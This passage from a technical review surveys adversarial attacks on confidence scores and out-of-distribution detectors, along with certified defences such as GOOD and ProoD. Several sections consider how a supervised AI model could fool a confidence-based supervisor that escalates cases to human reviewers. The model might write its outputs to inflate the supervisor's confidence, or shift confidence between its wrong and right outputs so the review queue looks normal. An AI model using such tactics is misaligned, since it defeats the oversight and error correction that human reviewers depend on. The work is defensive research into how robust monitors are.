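| Largest change per pixel | Familiar images lowered | Unfamiliar images raised |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| 4/255 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| 8/255 | 0.28 | 0.04 |

On CIFAR-10, getting unfamiliar images accepted was easier than getting familiar ones rejected. The energy score showed the same pattern at the largest attack size, with an AUROC of 0.21 against attacks that lowered familiar images' scores and 0.03 against attacks that raised unfamiliar images' scores. The most robust standard detector tested, which measures how close an input is to the boundaries between classes, still fell to 0.36 and 0.18. On CIFAR-100, the energy score did slightly worse against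 lowering than against raising (0.02 and 0.05), so a developer can't assume that one direction is always harder. Stoica and colleagues' defence, which takes the median score over 25 noisy copies of the input, brought the AUROC against the strongest raising attack on CIFAR-10 back to between 0.51 and 0.59, not far above chance (0.5).

### Attacks on the classifier and attacks on the detector

Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, complain that researchers use "robust" for two different things. It can mean that a detector flags inputs altered only to make the classifier choose a wrong label, or that it withstands attempts to change its own output. Chen and colleagues and Stoica and colleagues tested attacks on the detector. Sehwag and colleagues targeted the classifier's confidence, but ODIN and the calibrated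 classifier both depend on that confidence, so in practice the attack affected the detectors too.

Lorenz and colleagues tested attacks on the classifier only. They collected 16 "post-hoc" detectors, which developers can add to a finished classifier without retraining it, and measured how well each one told altered images from untouched ones. They used three attacks that spread their changes over the whole image, along with a version of PGD confined to a patch. PGD pushes the classifier's error as high as it can within the limit, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one large step, and DeepFool looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. On ImageNet, with a standard network called ResNet-50, at least 93% of the attacks fooled the classifier. A selection of the detectors had these AUROCs:

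| Detector | PGD | FGSM | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| ODIN | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Energy | 0.001 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| ASH (activation shaping) | 0.002 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.9995 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, a later variant | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

The PGD column is the most relevant to confident errors. The attacker hadn't tried to fool any detector, yet the softmax score was higher for an altered, misclassified image than for a normal one about 96% of the time. PGD keeps altering the image after the label has changed, and each further step tends to make the classifier more certain of the wrong answer. DeepFool stops just past the boundary between two labels, where the classifier is still uncertain, and the softmax score reflects some of that uncertainty.

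Flagging inputs with suspiciously high scores would catch these particular images, but an attacker could easily evade the check by stopping PGD as soon as the score looked ordinary.

Lorenz and colleagues judge all 16 detectors inadequate but credit two, both based on Mahalanobis distance, with partial robustness, which they attribute to the use of covariance. On this network, the plain Mahalanobis detector has an AUROC of 0.9995 against PGD but is close to chance against the two other attacks in the table. None of these attacks was designed to evade the detector. When Chen and colleagues did target it, changes of a single brightness level lowered the Mahalanobis score's AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.89 to 0.33. The two studies used different networks and test images, so comparing them doesn't show exactly how much an attacker gains by targeting the detector. But the near-perfect result against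 PGD is no reason to expect the detector to withstand an attack designed to evade it.

Carlini and Wagner showed in 2017 that detectors for adversarial inputs fail against adaptive attacks, which take the detector into account. Sehwag and colleagues found the same with attacks that start from unfamiliar images. They wrote the detectors' measurements into the attack's objective, and with a detector called MagNet in place, up to 97.3% of the altered images still got the label the attacker wanted. Lorenz and colleagues' roadmap for testing OOD detectors has four levels, the last of which is adaptive attacks. They expect detectors to fail at that level, but they don't think surviving such attacks should be the ultimate goal of an OOD detector.

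A picture of a dog with slightly altered pixels is still a picture of a dog, so Chen and colleagues reasonably argue that detectors should treat such images as familiar even when the classifier gets them wrong. In their test with one-level changes on CIFAR-10, the detectors flagged between 4% and 13% of the images altered to fool the classifier, at thresholds that would have flagged 5% of untouched ones. The detectors may therefore have been working as they should, but that doesn't help anyone who relies on them to find a supervisor's mistakes.

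### Vision-language models

Most of these experiments use fairly small image classifiers. Vision-language models such as CLIP learn from a much wider range of material by matching images with written descriptions, and this might make their confidence harder to corrupt. In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) tested detection of adversarial images on three CLIP-style models. Like Lorenz and colleagues, they used altered versions of familiar images, not unfamiliar ones.

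Softmax confidence was inconsistent at detecting adversarial inputs. Its AUROC ranged from 0.58 to above 0.99 depending on the dataset, the model and the attack. Against a Carlini-Wagner attack, it was between 0.66 and 0.73 on CIFAR-10 and at least 0.98 on Tiny-ImageNet, a cut-down version of ImageNet. A developer who had tested only on Tiny-ImageNet would have trusted it far too much.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far's own detector compares the image with many general descriptions, not just the class names, and turns the pattern of matches into 43 numbers. It also measures how much the pattern changes when the image is shifted or blurred slightly. A small network trained on examples of attacks uses the 43 numbers to classify the image as altered or unaltered. Against attacks that weren't designed to fool this detector, its AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.999. The AUROC stayed at 0.90 or higher when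 the researchers trained the detector on PGD alone and tested it on other attacks, so the detector had learned something more general than the traces of one method.

They then ran attacks that took the detector into account, making new altered images for each detector they compared. Over three attacks, their detector's AUROC averaged 0.79 on CIFAR-10 and 0.84 on STL-10, another set of photographs. Detectors based on Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours and similar measures averaged between 0.65 and 0.75. The richer signal helped, and the detector got worse under attack but did not fail completely. At an AUROC of 0.79, though, it rates a randomly chosen altered image as less suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one about a fifth of the time, and an attacker who can try repeatedly can keep the attempts that work.

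### Are pixel attacks realistic?

A common objection to this whole literature is that it assumes unrealistic attacks, since real attackers rarely have the network's parameters and nobody can adjust the light reaching a camera one brightness level at a time.

Sehwag and colleagues printed altered logos and custom signs and showed them to a traffic sign recogniser through a camera. They optimised the designs under random changes of lighting, angle and size so that the effect would survive printing and photographing. The recogniser gave the custom signs the label the attacker wanted 95.2% of the time. This attack could change the design by any amount, so the result is little evidence about invisible changes, but it does show that the effect can survive on physical signs.

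To test an attack without access to the model's parameters, the researchers targeted Clarifai's commercial content moderation service, which returned only its confidence scores. They started with 30 harmless images of digits, clothing and random noise, all of which the service labelled "safe". By querying the service repeatedly, they estimated which changes to an image would move it towards a chosen label, and they got every image labelled as each of "suggestive", "explicit", "gore" and "drugs". This took about 3,000 queries on average. The purpose of such an attack is to overwhelm human moderators with harmless pictures. False alarms can also happen by accident. Software that London's Metropolitan Police used to look for nudity reportedly flagged desert wallpapers.

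The average confidence in the false labels was 0.7. With an escalation threshold of 0.9, many of these cases would have gone to a person, which would stop an attacker who wants a confident error but help one who wants to waste moderators' time. Stoica and colleagues also report that black-box attacks could not reliably degrade their smoothed detector with pixel changes of up to 8/255. The objection therefore has some force, since most of the near-total failures in these experiments involved full access to the network, and attacks are harder without it.

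The supervised model writes the entire output that the supervisor reads, so it has more freedom than an attacker who must alter a finished image within a limit on pixel changes. To get a faulty proof accepted, it could write the proof in any way that kept the fault, varying the order, notation and amount of detail. However, it has to choose whole words, and it has no gradient to show which words would raise the score. The experiments on images show that a detector's score can change completely while the content stays the same, but they don't measure how often a search through words would find such a change.

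## Can confidence scores be corrupted while the answers stay the same?

Yes, and a check on accuracy won't reveal it. The supervisor in the earlier example made 160 confident errors among its 8,000 accepted verdicts and escalated another 2,000 cases. If 600 of the escalated verdicts are also wrong, its accuracy is 92.4%. Someone could then raise its confidence in those 600 wrong verdicts and lower it in 600 correct accepted ones, without changing any verdict. Accuracy would still be 92.4% and the reviewers would still get 2,000 cases, but all 760 errors would be among the accepted verdicts, and the selective risk would rise from 2% to 9.5%. The reviewers would find nothing to correct, which might even persuade the developer to send them fewer cases.

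Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, observe that developers would quickly notice a fall in accuracy and retrain or discard the model, whereas a system with corrupted confidence appears to work normally and stays in use. A model's owner can also exploit this. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes how to train a model to be unsure about a chosen group of inputs while still labeling them correctly, so that accuracy audits find nothing wrong. Checking accepted verdicts would catch the change in the example, though. If people label 500 of them, chosen at random, they should find about 10 errors before the attack and about 48 after it.

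### Swapping the order of right and wrong answers

Galil and El-Yaniv built an attack of this kind on image classifiers in 2021. It lowers the confidence score on images that the classifier gets right, raises it on images that the classifier gets wrong, and leaves every predicted label alone. Write $\kappa(x)$ for the confidence score on image $x$ and $\hat{y}(x)$ for the predicted label, and let $s$ be $+1$ if that label is wrong and $-1$ if it is right. The attacker looks for a small change $\delta$ that solves

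$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \; s\,\kappa(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{y}(x+\delta) = \hat{y}(x).$$

In one example, a classifier labels two pictures "tank", but one of them shows a pair of binoculars. At first it is confident about the tank and unsure about the binoculars. After the attack it still labels both "tank", but it is more confident about the binoculars.

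Reordering answers by confidence takes smaller changes than altering them. With two labels, a confidence of 0.75 corresponds to a gap of 1.10 between the logits, and a confidence of 0.70 to a gap of 0.85. Suppose the verdict at 0.75 is correct and the one at 0.70 is wrong. An attacker has to close the whole gap of 1.10 to flip the correct verdict, but can rank the wrong verdict above it by shrinking the first gap and widening the second by 0.13 each. Galil and El-Yaniv point out that an attack on the ranking can also partly succeed. Each wrong answer that ends up ranked above a right one makes the ranking worse, whereas an ordinary attack fails if it stops short of the boundary between two labels.

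This advantage shrinks when the developer has fixed the threshold beforehand. To raise the wrong verdict's confidence from 0.70 past a threshold of 0.90, an attacker must add 1.35 to its logit gap, which is more than it takes to flip the correct verdict. Galil and El-Yaniv mostly measure the ranking, so their figures apply most directly to a system that always keeps a given share of its most confident answers.

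### Results on ImageNet

The researchers ran the attack on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. The classifier EfficientNetB0 labels 77.67% of them correctly, and its AURC, multiplied by 1,000, is normally 69.1. A white-box attack that could change each pixel value by at most 0.005, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the AURC to 553.3. Accuracy stayed at exactly 77.67%. (The limit of 0.005 is about 1.3 of the usual 255 brightness steps, and the average change was about half of that.)

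To see how bad 553.3 is, compare it with the worst possible ranking, in which every wrong answer comes ahead of every right one. If the error rate is $e$, the selective risk is then 1 up to coverage $e$ and $e/\varphi$ at any higher coverage $\varphi$, so

$$\text{AURC}_{\max} = e + \int_e^1 \frac{e}{\varphi}\, d\varphi = e\left(1 + \ln \frac{1}{e}\right).$$

With $e = 0.2233$ this comes to 558 after multiplying by 1,000, and the attack got within 1% of it. A user who kept only the most confident 20% of predictions would get almost nothing but wrong ones, as the caption under the paper's risk-coverage curves states. (The paper's introduction words this as if only about 20% of the most confident predictions were wrong, which an area of 553.3 rules out.)

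Confidence scores that combine several predictions did somewhat better. A deep ensemble averages the softmax scores of several separately trained networks. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times with random parts switched off and measures how uncertain the averaged output is. This resembles giving a judge the same case several times. In the table, the black-box attacker computed the changes on substitute networks and queried the target only for its labels. Every attack had the same limit of 0.005.

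| Confidence score | Attacker's access | AURC before | AURC after | Random order | Worst order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, EfficientNetB0 | black-box | 69 | 185 | 223 | 558 |
| Softmax, EfficientNetB0 | white-box | 69 | 553 | 223 | 558 |
| Ensemble of five ResNet50s | black-box, other kinds of network as substitutes | 63.8 | 182.1 | 224 | 559 |
| Ensemble of five ResNet50s | black-box, other ResNet50s as substitutes | 63.8 | 279.1 | 224 | 559 |
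| Ensemble of five ResNet50s | white-box | 64 | 523 | 224 | 559 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, MobileNetV2, 30 runs | black-box | 95 | 213 | 282 | 639 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, MobileNetV2, 30 runs | white-box | 95 | 623 | 282 | 639 |

An AURC above the "random order" column means the user would do better to ignore the confidence score and pick cases at random. Every white-box attack in the table exceeded that value. The only black-box attack that did so used matching substitutes, so an attacker gains a lot from knowing what kind of network the target is. With ten times the limit, the black-box attacks on EfficientNetB0 and on the ensemble also exceeded it, while Monte Carlo dropout reached 275, just below it.

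The strongest white-box attack on Monte Carlo dropout targeted the softmax score of a single ordinary run, not the random runs from which the method computes confidence. An attacker therefore doesn't always need to know how the developer computes confidence. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) reports that small changes to an image can also raise or lower the uncertainty of Bayesian neural networks, which assign each parameter a probability distribution instead of a single value. Lowering the uncertainty was harder on unfamiliar images.

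Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked SelectiveNet, which has a separate output trained to decide which images to reject. Their version, built on VGG16, accepted 77.8% of CIFAR-10 test images and got 0.67% of the accepted ones wrong. The attack raised that error rate to 8.29% at the same coverage. The network mislabels 646 of the 10,000 test images. It accepted about 52 of these before the attack and practically all of them afterwards, so no attack at that coverage could have done more damage.

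### Can recalibration repair the scores?

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, compared four ways of corrupting confidence without changing labels. Their main attacks needed no access to the network's parameters, but the attacker did see its confidence scores. On a ResNet-50 network that classified 88.1% of CIFAR-100 images correctly, the results were:

| Attack | What happens to the scores | Expected calibration error | Average confidence |
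|---|---|---|---|
| None | unchanged | 0.052 | 0.916 |
| Underconfidence | all go down | 0.540 | 0.465 |
| Overconfidence | all go up | 0.124 | 0.996 |
| Maximum miscalibration | down on right answers, up on wrong ones | 0.606 | 0.502 |
| Random confidence | each moves towards a random target | 0.558 | 0.514 |

The maximum miscalibration attack has the same aim as Galil and El-Yaniv's and took 73 queries per image on average. The overconfidence attack could be the worst of the four for a supervisor, although it looks the mildest by calibration error because near-total confidence is not far from the network's 88% accuracy. If the average confidence is 0.996, at most 4% of cases can score below 0.9. Since about 12% of the answers are wrong, at least two thirds of the errors would pass a threshold of 0.9 unflagged.

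Raising confidence took more queries than lowering it. For ResNet-50 images that started near 0.9, lowering the score by ten points took 8.5 queries on average, and raising it by the same amount took 36.5. For a vision transformer, the figures were 20 and 884. Part of the difference comes from the softmax scale, since going from 0.9 to 0.99 requires a much larger change in the logits than going from 0.9 to 0.8.

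Recalibration mostly failed. Temperature scaling reduced the ResNet-50's calibration error on untouched images to 0.034, but after a maximum miscalibration attack the error was 0.643, no better than without scaling. The researchers' own "compression scaling", which moves low scores into a higher, narrower range, worked best overall. It kept the error after the attack to 0.218 on CIFAR-100 and to between 0.065 and 0.097 for the same kind of network on two easier datasets.

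However, compression scaling would do little to help a supervisor. It relies on most answers being correct, so that low scores are usually too low. As described, it isn't designed to move right answers back above wrong ones, and raising low scores would leave fewer cases to escalate. Calibration error can therefore fall a great deal while the choice of cases for human review stays as bad as the attack made it. The same caution applies to proofs about calibration, such as the worst-case bounds that *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) derives.

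Detectors for adversarial inputs also worked less well on these attacks than on attacks that change labels. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC fell from 0.998 to 0.894 for a Mahalanobis detector and from 1.00 to 0.72 for a detector based on image frequencies. However, the frequency detector still had an AUROC of 0.99 against a white-box attack on traffic signs.

### Does adversarial training help?

Galil and El-Yaniv tested one adversarially trained version of EfficientNetB0 and concluded that the training gave no significant protection. At the limit of 0.005, the trained version's AURC reached 570, slightly worse than the ordinary version's 553. At a limit of 0.0005 it did much better, with 145 against 292. But saving the picture as an ordinary image file would erase a change that small, which is about an eighth of a brightness step.

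Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, are more optimistic. They took 23 image classifiers from RobustBench, a public collection of models trained to withstand attacks, and measured how far an attacker could push each model's uncertainty up and down. They also give a theoretical reason to expect protection. Suppose there are two classes, the true probability of the first is $z$, and an attacker can shift the classifier's output by $\beta$. Adversarial training then settles on the output

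$$\alpha = z - \beta\,(2z - 1),$$

which is closer to one half than $z$ is. With $z = 0.95$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the output is 0.86. An attacker who wants to create false confidence has to start from further back. At a threshold of 0.9, though, the supervisor would also escalate this case when nobody was attacking it, so the protection costs reviewers' time.

The experiments partly support this. After an attack that raised confidence on every image, 10 of the 15 CIFAR-10 models and 4 of the 8 ImageNet models were still not overconfident on average. But attacks did distort how the models ranked images by confidence. Ledda and colleagues mixed CIFAR-10 images with images from ten classes the models had never seen, and raised the models' confidence on the unseen classes only. For five of the six models they tested, the AUROC for telling the two groups apart fell from 0.82–0.84 to 0.64–0.68. For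 the sixth, it fell from 0.84 to 0.35. In the researchers' earlier work on undefended models, even small changes could make a model more confident on every unfamiliar image than on any familiar one, so adversarial training does limit the damage.

Ledda and colleagues acknowledge that the theory covers only two classes and assumes that training reaches an ideal balance between attacker and classifier. They also didn't run the selective attack, which pushes confidence in right and wrong answers in opposite directions. Obadinma and colleagues did run it, on three RobustBench models for CIFAR-100. Calibration errors rose only to 0.21 to 0.25, but they started at 0.14 to 0.19, and the models classified just 62% to 69% of images correctly. A supervisor like these models would resist attacks on its confidence partly because its confidence scores were already less reliable.

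### Knowing which answers are wrong

Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge a weakness in their attack: the attacker has to know which predictions are wrong, because that determines whether to push a score up or down. Someone attacking thousands of images may have no way to find out. They suggest that the attacker could either use another accurate model in place of the true labels, or ignore the true labels and raise confidence in one label, such as "approve the loan".

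In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) attacked four models that answer questions about pictures. The attacker had full access to the model and could change each pixel by up to 8/255, but the written answer had to stay the same, character for character. The researchers tested seven confidence scores on three sets of questions, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Before the attack, the median AUROC across the seven scores was between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the model and the question set. An attacker who knew which answers were wrong lowered every median to 0.09 or less.

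An attacker who doesn't know which answers are right can instead treat confident answers as right and unsure answers as wrong. When tested on two of the seven scores, this attack lowered the AUROC to between 0.26 and 0.46. It didn't fall further because an attacker guided only by the original confidence can at best reverse the ranking, which turns an AUROC of 0.8 into 0.2. Getting close to zero requires other information about which answers are wrong.

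The attack also worked against a fixed confidence threshold. Khanmohammadi and colleagues set a threshold that let through 10% of wrong answers on untouched pictures. Under attack, it let through up to 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously stopped. Taking the confidence score from a separate model helped only if the attacker couldn't query that model or compute its gradients.

A supervised model may be able to tell which of its supervisor's verdicts are wrong, even though an outsider often can't. If it has information about a hidden bug in a program it wrote, it can identify "acceptable" as the wrong verdict even if the supervisor can't find the bug. This is an inference from what the attack requires, since none of these experiments involved a supervised model attacking its supervisor. It applies only where the supervised model has more information about the case than the supervisor.

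The supervised model would still have to move the score by changing whole words. Dang and colleagues had a similar problem with networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as accounts linked by payments, where an attacker can only add or remove whole links. Changing a single link often accidentally changed the label. Even so, they easily raised confidence to nearly 1, and with a better search they could also lower it while mostly preserving the labels. They had white-box access, so this shows only that discrete inputs don't prevent such attacks by themselves. For text, *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that the confidence language models state in words can change even when their answer doesn't.

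A supervised model could get its bad outputs accepted without identifying them, by writing everything in a style that raised the supervisor's confidence. In the example of 10,000 outputs, all 760 errors would get through, but the reviewers' queue would drop from 2,000 cases to none, and somebody would probably ask why. If the model could identify its bad outputs, it could raise the supervisor's confidence on the 600 that would otherwise be queued and lower it on 600 good ones that wouldn't, keeping the queue at 2,000.

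## Which defences have been proved to work, and how far do the proofs reach?

For some image classifiers, researchers can prove that confidence on a given unfamiliar image stays low even if an attacker changes every pixel by two or three brightness levels. Obtaining these proofs reduces accuracy only slightly, but they are usually too weak to guarantee that a confidence threshold will catch the altered image, and they don't apply to the meaning of a text. Most other defences are supported only by experiments, and a defence that withstands one attack often fails against a better one.

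### Training on altered unfamiliar images

Outlier Exposure failed under attack because it trains the classifier to be undecided only about unfamiliar pictures in their unaltered form. The obvious remedy is to search, for each unfamiliar training picture, for the small change that makes the classifier most confident, and then to train the classifier to be undecided about the changed picture. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proposed this in the paper that contains the ReLU theorem. Their method is ACET, short for Adversarial Confidence Enhanced Training. As Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) describe it in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, the penalty for an unfamiliar picture $u$ is

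$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \log \text{Conf}(u + \delta),$$

where Conf is the largest softmax probability.

ALOE, the defence by Chen and colleagues, alters the familiar pictures as well. It trains the classifier to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} -\log p_y(x+\delta)\Big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{u}\Big[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(u+\delta)\Big].$$

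The first term penalises wrong answers on altered versions of a familiar picture $x$ with label $y$. The second is smallest when the classifier gives all $K$ classes equal confidence on an altered unfamiliar picture. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5.

Outlier Exposure combined with ODIN had an AUROC of 0.34 against changes of one brightness level on CIFAR-10. ALOE combined with ODIN had 0.93, a gain of 58.4 points. Both parts of ALOE's training contributed, since training on altered familiar images alone gave 0.67 and adding unaltered unfamiliar images gave 0.78. But at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, ALOE with ODIN still accepted 42% of the altered unfamiliar ones, and on CIFAR-100 it accepted 88.5%. These figures also come from the researchers' own attack, a ten-step search much like the one used in training.

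A similar method shows why that matters. The five researchers behind ALOE also developed ATOM, which selects its unfamiliar training pictures by "outlier mining". They released ATOM models along with their own ACET models, and reported nearly perfect AUROCs against changes of up to 8/255. Meinke and colleagues attacked these models with changes of at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a third of that size. They altered only the unfamiliar images. Over four sources of such images, the AUROCs were:

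| Released model | Unaltered images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| ATOM, CIFAR-10 | 0.94 to 0.997 | 0.09 to 0.40 |
| ACET, CIFAR-10 | 0.91 to 0.999 | 0.81 to 0.98 |
| ATOM, CIFAR-100 | 0.64 to 0.99 | 0.002 to 0.15 |
| ACET, CIFAR-100 | 0.80 to 0.96 | 0.00 to 0.02 |

Earlier attacks had probably missed these changes because the defences train the network to give the same undecided output everywhere around an unfamiliar picture. Where the output is flat, the gradient is zero, so projected gradient descent has no direction to follow and stops, even though there may be a spot nearby where the confidence is high. Meinke and colleagues therefore started their searches from several points, including a low-contrast version of the picture, and added a search that uses no gradients.

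The ACET model for CIFAR-10 remained robust under attack. But when Meinke and colleagues trained their own ACET model with a different set of unfamiliar images, its AUROC under attack fell to between 0.04 and 0.40. Since the same method produced both a robust model and a fragile one, a developer would have to test each trained model separately. Meinke and colleagues didn't attack ALOE, and its AUROC of 0.93 might also fall under a stronger attack.

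### Bounding the confidence layer by layer

A certificate is a proof that covers every change within the limit, including those nobody has tried, whereas a failed attack shows only that one search found nothing. Bitterwolf and colleagues built a training method called GOOD (Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection) around such proofs. It uses interval bound propagation.

1. Replace each pixel value $x_i$ by the range from $x_i - \epsilon$ to $x_i + \epsilon$.
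2. For each unit in the next layer, compute the highest possible weighted sum by combining positive weights with the upper ends of the ranges and negative weights with the lower ends. Do the opposite for the lowest possible sum.
3. Apply the ReLU to both ends of the new range, and repeat steps 2 and 3 for each further layer.
4. At the last layer, compute an upper bound $g_{kl}$ on the gap between the logits of every pair of classes $k$ and $l$.
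5. Put these bounds into the softmax formula. For every altered image $x'$ within the limit,

$$\text{Conf}(x') \le \max_k \frac{1}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{-g_{kl}}}, \qquad g_{kk} = 0.$$

For example, take two pixels with values 0.6 and 0.3, and let each change by up to 0.01. A unit that computes $2x_1 - 3x_2 + 0.1$ outputs 0.4 on the original pixels. Its highest possible output is $2(0.61) - 3(0.29) + 0.1 = 0.45$ and its lowest is 0.35. A second unit computes $2x_2 - x_1$, which ranges from $-0.03$ to $0.03$, so its output after the ReLU is between 0 and 0.03. If the next layer adds the first output to twice the second, the method gives an upper bound of $0.45 + 0.06 = 0.51$.

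The true maximum is only 0.45. The first unit peaks when $x_1$ is high and $x_2$ is low, and the second peaks when $x_1$ is low and $x_2$ is high, but interval bound propagation treats the two outputs as if they could peak together. The bound is still valid, since it can only be too high. In a deep network, the excess accumulates from layer to layer until the bound is useless. GOOD reduces the problem by minimising the bound during training, which favours weights that make it fairly tight, but the method works only with rather shallow networks.

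Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate the result with a picture of a chimpanzee, which belongs to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. An ordinary classifier is overconfident on this picture. Outlier Exposure has low confidence on the original, but becomes overconfident after an attack that changes each pixel by at most 0.01, or about two and a half brightness levels. For the GOOD classifier, the proof guarantees that no change of that size can raise the confidence in any class above 22.7%. With ten classes, a confidence of 10% is maximal uncertainty. If the gaps between the top logit and the other nine all have the same bound, a confidence bound of 22.7% means that each gap is at most about 1.

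The method computes such a bound separately for each image, and the bounds vary. To summarise them over a dataset, the researchers report a guaranteed AUROC, calculated as if the classifier gave every unfamiliar image the highest confidence that the proof allows. For a house-number classifier, with changes of up to 0.03, the guaranteed AUROC against three sets of photographs was between 0.97 and 0.99. The classifier was slightly more accurate than one trained in the ordinary way (96.3% against 95.5%).

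CIFAR-10 was much harder. GOOD's training collection of unfamiliar pictures contained some animals and vehicles from the CIFAR-10 classes, and forcing low confidence on those also lowered confidence on genuine CIFAR-10 pictures. The researchers' preferred version therefore enforces the guarantee on only the easiest 80% of the collection. Its guaranteed AUROC against pictures from CIFAR-100 was 0.42, which is below chance but better than Outlier Exposure's 0.11 under an actual attack.

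A classifier of handwritten digits shows the same problem more clearly. The researchers tested GOOD on handwritten letters, which it had not seen in training. Its average confidence was 98.4% on digits and 27.1% on letters, while an ordinary classifier averaged 91.5% on letters. GOOD's AUROC was 0.99 on unaltered images. When each pixel could change by up to 0.3, the best attack lowered the AUROC to 0.54, and the guaranteed minimum was 0.03. The true worst case is between 0.03 and 0.54. The certificates are therefore strongest when unfamiliar inputs look nothing like familiar ones, but a supervisor's hardest cases are likely to be bad answers that are almost indistinguishable from good ones.

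### Adding a certified detector to an ordinary classifier

GOOD needs a classifier simple enough for interval bound propagation, which limits its accuracy. Meinke and colleagues avoid this by using two networks. In their method, ProoD, an ordinary deep classifier chooses the label, and a small five-layer network estimates the probability $p(i \mid x)$ that the image is familiar. The final probability of label $y$ is

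$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, i)\, p(i \mid x) + \frac{1}{K}\big(1 - p(i \mid x)\big),$$

where $p(y \mid x, i)$ is the ordinary classifier's output. If the small network is sure that the image is unfamiliar, each of the $K$ labels gets $1/K$, whatever the classifier's output.

Only the small network needs a certificate. Suppose an attack makes the classifier completely certain of some label, so that $p(y \mid x, i) = 1$. If interval bound propagation shows that $p(i \mid x')$ can't exceed $q$ anywhere within the limit, the final confidence is still at most

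$$\frac{K-1}{K}\, q + \frac{1}{K}.$$

With ten classes and $q = 0.2$, the bound is 0.28. For a supervisor with two verdicts, it would be 0.6 for the same $q$, and a threshold of 0.9 would guarantee a flag as long as $q$ was below 0.8.

ProoD is almost as accurate as an ordinary classifier. It classified 94.99% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, against 95.01% for the ordinary classifier, and 77.16% of CIFAR-100 images, against 77.38%. On unaltered unfamiliar images, it did about as well as Outlier Exposure. The next table compares ProoD and Outlier Exposure when each pixel of the unfamiliar images may change by up to 0.01.

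| Classifier trained on | Unfamiliar images | Outlier Exposure, AUROC under attack | ProoD, AUROC under attack | ProoD, guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| CIFAR-10 | classrooms | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| CIFAR-100 | house numbers | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Nine types of animal | aircraft | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

The last two columns nearly agree, so a stronger attack of the same kind could do little more damage. This is an advantage over ATOM and ACET, whose true robustness is unknown.

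ProoD also avoids the growing confidence far from the training data that the ReLU theorem describes. Its designers force all the weights in the small network's output layer to be negative, and the ReLUs in the last hidden layer can't produce negative outputs. If at least one of these outputs keeps growing as an input moves outward along a ray, the negative weights drive the small network's logit towards minus infinity. Then $p(i \mid x)$ approaches 0, and the final confidence approaches $1/K$. The proof requires this growth. Meinke and colleagues searched for directions in which confidence stayed high, but it fell in all 100 that the search produced.

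### A guarantee that does not support a threshold

Someone who relies on an uncertainty flag has to choose a threshold, and the guarantee gives almost no protection once they do. At the threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, ProoD accepted 9.1% of the unaltered house numbers and 100% of the altered ones. For the four sources of unfamiliar images tested with CIFAR-10, the proof could guarantee the rejection of at most 0.1% of altered images. Meinke and colleagues acknowledge that no current method, including theirs, can provide useful guarantees of this kind.

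This is compatible with a guaranteed AUROC of 0.53. Altered house numbers score higher than about half of the familiar images, including the least confident 5%, which determine the threshold. To catch half the altered images, a developer would have to flag roughly half the familiar ones too.

Part of the reason is a setting the researchers chose to improve ordinary performance. They trained the small network as if half of all inputs were unfamiliar, which made $p(i \mid x)$ low even for many familiar images. To correct this, they added a constant $\Delta$ to its logit, which multiplies the odds that an image is familiar by $e^{\Delta}$. For CIFAR-10, $\Delta$ was 3, so the odds rose about twentyfold. If the proof had shown that $p(i \mid x')$ stays below 0.1 around some image, the bound after this correction would be 0.69, and the bound on the final confidence would rise from 0.19 to 0.72.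 A smaller $\Delta$ keeps a stronger guarantee, but the system then gives familiar inputs lower confidence and escalates more of them.

ProoD's certificates also apply only to altered versions of unfamiliar images. They don't cover a familiar image that an attacker has altered so that the classifier gets it wrong, and so they wouldn't help with a bad answer to an ordinary question. (Meinke and colleagues did combine their detector with a classifier trained to resist attacks on familiar images. The combination kept that classifier's accuracy, but this adds no certificate for familiar images.)

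### Proofs about calibration

Emde and colleagues derive worst-case bounds for a whole set of predictions under attack. They give an exact formula for a bound on the Brier score, and they compute approximate bounds on the expected calibration error by solving an optimisation problem. In its simplest form, the Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

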